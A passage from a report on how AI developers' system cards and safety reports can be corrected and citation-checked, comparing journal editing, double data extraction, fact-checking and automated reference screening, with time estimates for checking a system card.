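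| Mythos Preview: Eleos findings | No | Only in the card itself | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.6: earlier commitment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sonnet 4.6: BrowseComp score | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra: hallucination rate | Only in archived copies | Only in the post itself | In general terms, to a reporter | No |

None of the five records the effect on the conclusion. Developers may leave it out when there is none, but a reader can't distinguish that from a developer who never considered the question. "No effect" takes two words. For the Opus 4.6 commitment, a complete entry might read:

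> On 10 February 2026, we changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in section 1.2.3 because we had left out a word of our commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. The change does not affect our conclusions about Opus 4.6. Models that we don't class as frontier models will not need a sabotage risk report.

If a correction changes a conclusion, the developer should put a notice next to the conclusion as well as a line in the changelog, because most people who return to a long document go straight to the summary. The developer should also keep the old version online, so that anyone who cited it can see what they relied on, and correct any other documents that repeat the claim.

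Outside reviews need the same care with versions. METR (2026) reviewed both the 11 February and the 3 March versions of a sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and described in an appendix how its two reviews differed. For the February report on automated research, METR advises readers to use its original review, which covers the text Anthropic first sent. It promises another update if Anthropic's final changes affect its opinion.

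A checker who finds an error can send the developer the relevant row of the claim register with a proposed wording. Together, these supply the old text, the new text and the reason for the change. The developer is usually better placed to work out how the correction affects the conclusion, so the checker should ask it to do so. If the developer declines to make the change, the checker should record its reply next to the verdict in the register.

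## Which checking practices have been tested

A correction reaches readers only after the developer has published the error. Journals, conferences and universities have tried to catch errors earlier, and developers could copy their methods, but few people have measured how well they work. The most reliable evidence comes from controlled comparisons, in which similar people or documents are given different treatments, ideally assigned at random. Before-and-after studies are weaker evidence, and many practices are based only on custom.

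### Editing at medical journals

Wager and Middleton (2021), in *Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals*, reviewed 32 studies of what journals do to improve papers before publication, such as proofreading and checking references. Only three were randomised trials. More intensive editing was associated with fewer errors in references. Two studies found the same for giving authors instructions. The review's summary does not report the size of these effects.

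The errors that editors prevented were probably mostly bibliographic, because the review reports quotation errors separately. It also covers 66 surveys of reference accuracy, in which the median error rate was 38% for reference details and 20% for quotations. The surveys covered journal articles, so ordinary editing seems to leave many errors in place. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement over the last decade. The review's evidence is older than its date suggests, since the last literature search was in June 2007, long before authors had chatbots.

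### Asking authors for the passage

A journal could require authors to show where in a source their evidence appears. Bareket, Schonberg and Schonmann (2020), in *Make Quotations Great Again*, propose adding supporting information to each referenced claim. *How to Reduce Errors and Improve Transparency by Using More Precise Citations* proposes adding a few letters after each citation to show the location within the cited paper. Its authors have used the system in one of their own articles, which shows that it is practical but not that it prevents errors.

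Tamas and Kamminga's pilot, which collected spreadsheets from students, also tested feasibility. The course had no comparison group, and nobody counted citation errors before and after. The instructors' rule was to return a report for repair if a supporting sentence didn't exist or the source directly contradicted the claim. This rule should catch some bad citations, but the pilot can't show how many.

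The closest experiment comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers copy data from many studies into a standard form. Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, in *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, tested software that links each item on the form to its place in the study. They put 52 people into 26 pairs, and each pair used three methods on two studies each, in random order:

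| Method | Errors | Average time per study |
|---|---|---|
| One person copies the data with links, and the other verifies it | 18% | About 90 minutes |
| One person copies the data without links, and the other verifies it | 17% | About 90 minutes |
| Both copy the data independently, then settle differences | 17% | 142 minutes |

The final analysis of the trial changed some of these results. Error rates were 17%, 16% and 15%, and the odds of an error were 12% higher with links than with independent copying. Links also added about 20 minutes per article compared with ordinary verification, so the early abstract's finding that they took no extra time is out of date.

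So the passage column in a claim register probably won't make the first checker more accurate. This may be partly because the errors in this trial included omissions, and a link to one passage doesn't show whether someone overlooked another. The column still saves time for the next checker.

### One person or two

*Comparison of single versus double data extraction* (Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues, 2006) compared two ways of copying data from trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. In double extraction, two people worked independently and then resolved their differences. In single extraction, one person copied the data and a second person verified it. Single extraction produced more errors (a relative difference of 21.7%) but took 36.1% less time. Most of the estimated treatment effects did not differ substantially between the two methods.

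Both methods used two people, so the study can't show that two people make fewer errors than one, though the word "single" could lead readers to cite it for that claim. The study was also a pilot with only two pairs of reviewers, and the larger trial of the linking software found a much smaller advantage for independent work.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a second person reduces errors in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*. A hundred people copied data on side effects from trials of drugs and of other treatments, then cross-checked the results. The error rate per study fell by about a third, from 64.65% to 44.88% for drugs and from 59.90% to 39.54% for other treatments.

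The trial randomised which type of treatment people started with, but everyone's data went through the cross-check, so the fall in errors is a before-and-after result. Little else could have changed in the same data, but some people might have found their own mistakes just by looking again. Tang and colleagues suggest adding a third person because so many errors remained. If that person removed another third of those errors, more than a quarter of the studies would still contain errors.

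A review of the earlier research, *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, included only six studies and concluded that the evidence for established standards "seems weak". It found no study of whether training helps. Judging whether a source supports a claim is harder than copying a number, so a second checker may help more or less with citations than in these trials.

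### Cite-checking and fact-checking

Students edit most American law reviews and cite-check each article before publication. They collect the sources in the footnotes, compare each statement with the page cited for it, and ask the author for a source if a statement has none. Magazine fact-checkers use the writer's notes and recordings to check an article fact by fact, and often phone the people in it. GAO similarly links every sentence to its evidence.

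Cite-checking and fact-checking both cover far more than whether a reference exists. Cite-checking should catch unsupported claims and overclaims, but an editor who opens only the cited source may miss citation drift that began in an earlier one. Fact-checking is the better model for checking claims about a developer's own tests, because the checker can ask for unpublished evidence and speak to the people who produced it.

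These are good reasons to copy the routines, but long use doesn't show how many errors they catch. A developer could measure this by planting errors in a draft before the checkers see it. If the checkers found 16 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 94%. The planted errors would have to be realistic, such as a claim with its "may" deleted, since a checker who spots every invented paper could still miss most overclaims. The developer would also have to remove the planted errors before publication.

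### Automated reference screening

Conferences and journals have recently begun using software to look for invented references. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem built RefChecker, a tool that searches several databases and then the web, and ran it on accepted papers from four computing conferences (*Phantom References*, 2026). About one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two references that were probably invented. One scan of a whole conference cost about $0.04 per paper.

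All of those papers had passed peer review, so the study measures only what reviewers missed. Zhao and colleagues compared papers on the preprint archive arXiv with 30,981 that its moderators had rejected. By August 2025, invented references were 4.5 times as common in the rejected papers, yet an estimated 78.8% of all invented references got past the moderators. Moderators aren't expected to check reference lists, so this is a rough baseline for screening without a dedicated reference check.

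In January 2026, Sakai and colleagues called for automatic checks by authors before submission and by conference organisers afterwards. The organisers of ACL 2026 ran such a check on the final versions of accepted papers. Software flagged possible problems, and senior organisers reviewed every flag. They found more than 100 papers that cited nonexistent work and rejected them all. Reviewers had already caught many invented references, so the final check found errors that they had missed. ACL's statement doesn't give the number of false alarms, and readers can't tell from it how many invented references the check missed.

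ICLR, a machine learning conference, rejects papers with invented references. *The Lancet*'s journals screen submissions for references that don't appear in databases. In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, 林 (2026) interviews the deputy editor Sabine Kleinert and reports that current tools can't always recognise realistic invented references, so editors examine suspicious ones themselves.

To find out whether screening reduces errors, someone could repeat Sakai and colleagues' count on the 2026 ACL papers and compare it with 2025. But the number might fall even without screening, since Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* reports a Stanford study in which the newest language models hardly ever invented references. ACL could get a better answer by randomly choosing half of the accepted papers for early screening, telling their authors what it found, and then checking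 the final version of every accepted paper.

Most of this software checks only whether a source exists. Veracity, a tool that Nature (2026) used in an investigation, also flags irrelevant citations and citations of retracted papers. Finding an outdated source doesn't guarantee a correction. When researchers told review authors that their systematic reviews had cited retracted trials, 89% of the reviews were still uncorrected a year later.

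### The *BMJ* proposals and what followed

Peoples, Østbye and Yan (2023) suggested in the *BMJ* article *Burden of proof* that journals require a statement from authors on the integrity of the literature they cite. Duke Kunshan University's account of the article adds two proposals, checks by AI and a standard classification of errors. An earlier *BMJ* editorial, described in EASE's *Journals should police citations* (2009), had already argued that authors should formally take responsibility for the accuracy and interpretation of their references.

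AI checks have spread the furthest since 2023. Journals and conferences have also made authors' responsibility more explicit. *The Lancet*'s journals hold authors responsible for the accuracy of their references, and ICLR holds them responsible for anything a language model writes for them. But these general rules don't require authors to declare that they have read each source.

One journal has gone some way towards a classification. 岳 (2026), in *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制*, reports that the Chinese journal 《科学技术与工程》 (Science Technology and Engineering) now treats several practices as serious misconduct:

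- inventing a reference
- citing a real work for content that it doesn't contain, to prop up an argument
- padding the list with works the author hasn't read
- passing off a secondary citation as a direct one.

Authors can have their paper retracted and be banned for three to five years or permanently. Software that searches for titles can enforce only the rule against invented references. An editor has to read the source or ask the author for proof to enforce the other rules.

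Peoples and colleagues point to conflict-of-interest statements as a proof of concept. Those statements show that journals can get authors to sign something, but not that signing would make citations more accurate. The closest evidence is Wager and Middleton's finding about instructions to authors. That finding concerned errors in references, which may not have included unsupported claims.

A journal could test the idea by asking a random half of its authors to sign. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in major errors from 8% to 4%, it would need this many citations in each group:

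*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.08 − 0.04)² ≈ 549

That is about 14 papers per group if each paper has 40 citations. In practice, the journal would need more papers, because a careless author is likely to make several errors in the same paper. The trial would still be small by medical standards.

### The practices compared

The table includes tracing claims to their first source and looking for newer versions, two practices that citation researchers use but editors rarely require. Times that don't come from a study are rough guesses.

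| Practice | Failures it can catch | Evidence that it works | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More intensive journal editing | Mostly bibliographic errors | Comparative studies, few of them randomised | Varies by journal |
| Instructions to authors | Errors in references | Two comparative studies | Minutes per author |
| Passage supplied with each claim | Unsupported, overclaimed | Student pilot without a control group; links did not reduce errors in a randomised trial of data extraction | About 20 extra minutes per article in that trial |
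| One person checks, a second verifies | Unsupported, overclaimed | Cross-checking cut data extraction errors by about a third, before and after | About 90 minutes for 121 data items |
| Two people check independently | Unsupported, overclaimed | Slightly to moderately fewer errors than verification in two controlled comparisons | 142 minutes for 121 data items |
| Law review cite-checking | Fabricated, unsupported, overclaimed | Custom | Days per article |
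| Magazine fact-checking | Fabricated, unsupported, overclaimed, some drifted | Custom | Days for a long article |
| Automated reference screening | Fabricated; outdated if the tool covers retractions | Finds errors that reviewers missed; effect on published error rates not established | About $0.04 per paper, plus time to confirm flags |
| Signed statement by authors | None directly | Proposal | Minutes to sign, hours to do honestly |
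| Tracing a claim to its first source | Drifted, secondary citations | Case studies such as Greenberg's | An hour or more per claim |
| Looking for newer versions | Outdated | Finds changes, but authors often don't act on them | A minute or two per source |

A safety team that has to choose should probably start with automated screening, because it takes few resources. But screening doesn't catch overclaims, which are likely to be a bigger problem in a system card than invented papers. Of the practices that can catch overclaims, using a second checker has the best evidence, though that evidence comes from a different task.

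### Hours to check a system card

Suppose a system card contains 200 citations to about 120 different sources, based on Mogull's average of 1.66 quotations per reference. The next table compares checking every citation with checking 20 that support critical claims and a random 30 of the rest. A second person grades 50 citations in the full check and only the 20 critical ones in the smaller check.

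| Task | Assumption | Every citation | Critical claims and sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the claims in a register | 2 minutes per citation | 6.7 hours | 6.7 hours |
| Confirm each source and save a copy | 3 minutes per source | 6.0 hours | 6.0 hours |
| Read the source against the claim | 10 minutes per citation | 33.3 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Grade again, by a second person | 10 minutes per citation | 8.3 hours | 3.3 hours |
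| Settle disagreements | 6 minutes each, for a fifth of the citations graded twice | 1.0 hour | 0.4 hours |
| Write up the errors | 10 minutes each, for 17% of the citations read | 5.7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Total | | 61 hours | 26 hours |

The full check would take one person about a week and a half, and the smaller one a little over three days. Reading time affects the total most: the full check takes 40 hours at five minutes per citation and 103 hours at 20 minutes. The ten minutes assumed here is longer than the roughly one minute per item in the data extraction trial because a citation checker often opens a new document for a single claim. People in the trial already had each study open and copied more than a hundred items from it.

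The total also depends on whether "200 citations" counts the references or the times they are cited. If the card lists 200 references and cites them 332 times in total, the full check takes about 95 hours.

A language model could screen the other 150 citations in the smaller check. If 8% of them are bad and the model has the 80% catch rate and 10% false-alarm rate used earlier, it would flag about 23. Reading those would add roughly four hours, which seems worthwhile.

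### When the evidence is unpublished

These estimates are for a checker who can open every source. A developer may take weeks to answer a request for an internal test report, or may refuse it. The work can also grow far beyond citation checking once an outsider gets access, as it did in METR's November study.

Automated screening is the practice least suited to checking a developer's internal reports. The databases it uses don't list these reports, so a tool would either flag all of them or skip them, and neither result would show whether they exist. Screening is still useful for the outside papers that a card cites.

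The findings on second checkers should apply better to AI safety documents, if the developer has the second check done before publication. Copying scores from a test log into a system card is much like copying results from a trial into a review. A second employee who compared every figure with the log might have caught the figures that Anthropic published under the wrong model's name. The trials of second checkers give less reason to expect a colleague to notice a badly worded survey question, because participants checked data against a source and did not judge the source itself.

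Asking for the supporting passage might be more useful for unpublished evidence than for journal articles, since journal readers can usually find the source. A developer that can't publish a report could still quote the two or three sentences its claim relies on, along with the number of tests and the date. Outside readers could then compare the claim's wording with the quotation and spot an overclaim. But they couldn't tell whether the finding was withdrawn in the next paragraph, so someone with access to the full report would have to confirm that the quotation was fair.

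Journals and conferences also have power over authors that nobody has over a developer's publications. ACL could refuse to publish more than 100 papers that had already passed review. A developer publishes its own system card, often on the day it releases the model, and the people who check the card usually have no authority to delay either. A developer could give its checkers some of an editor's power by letting them hold back any critical claim they grade as unsupported until its authors fix or remove it.
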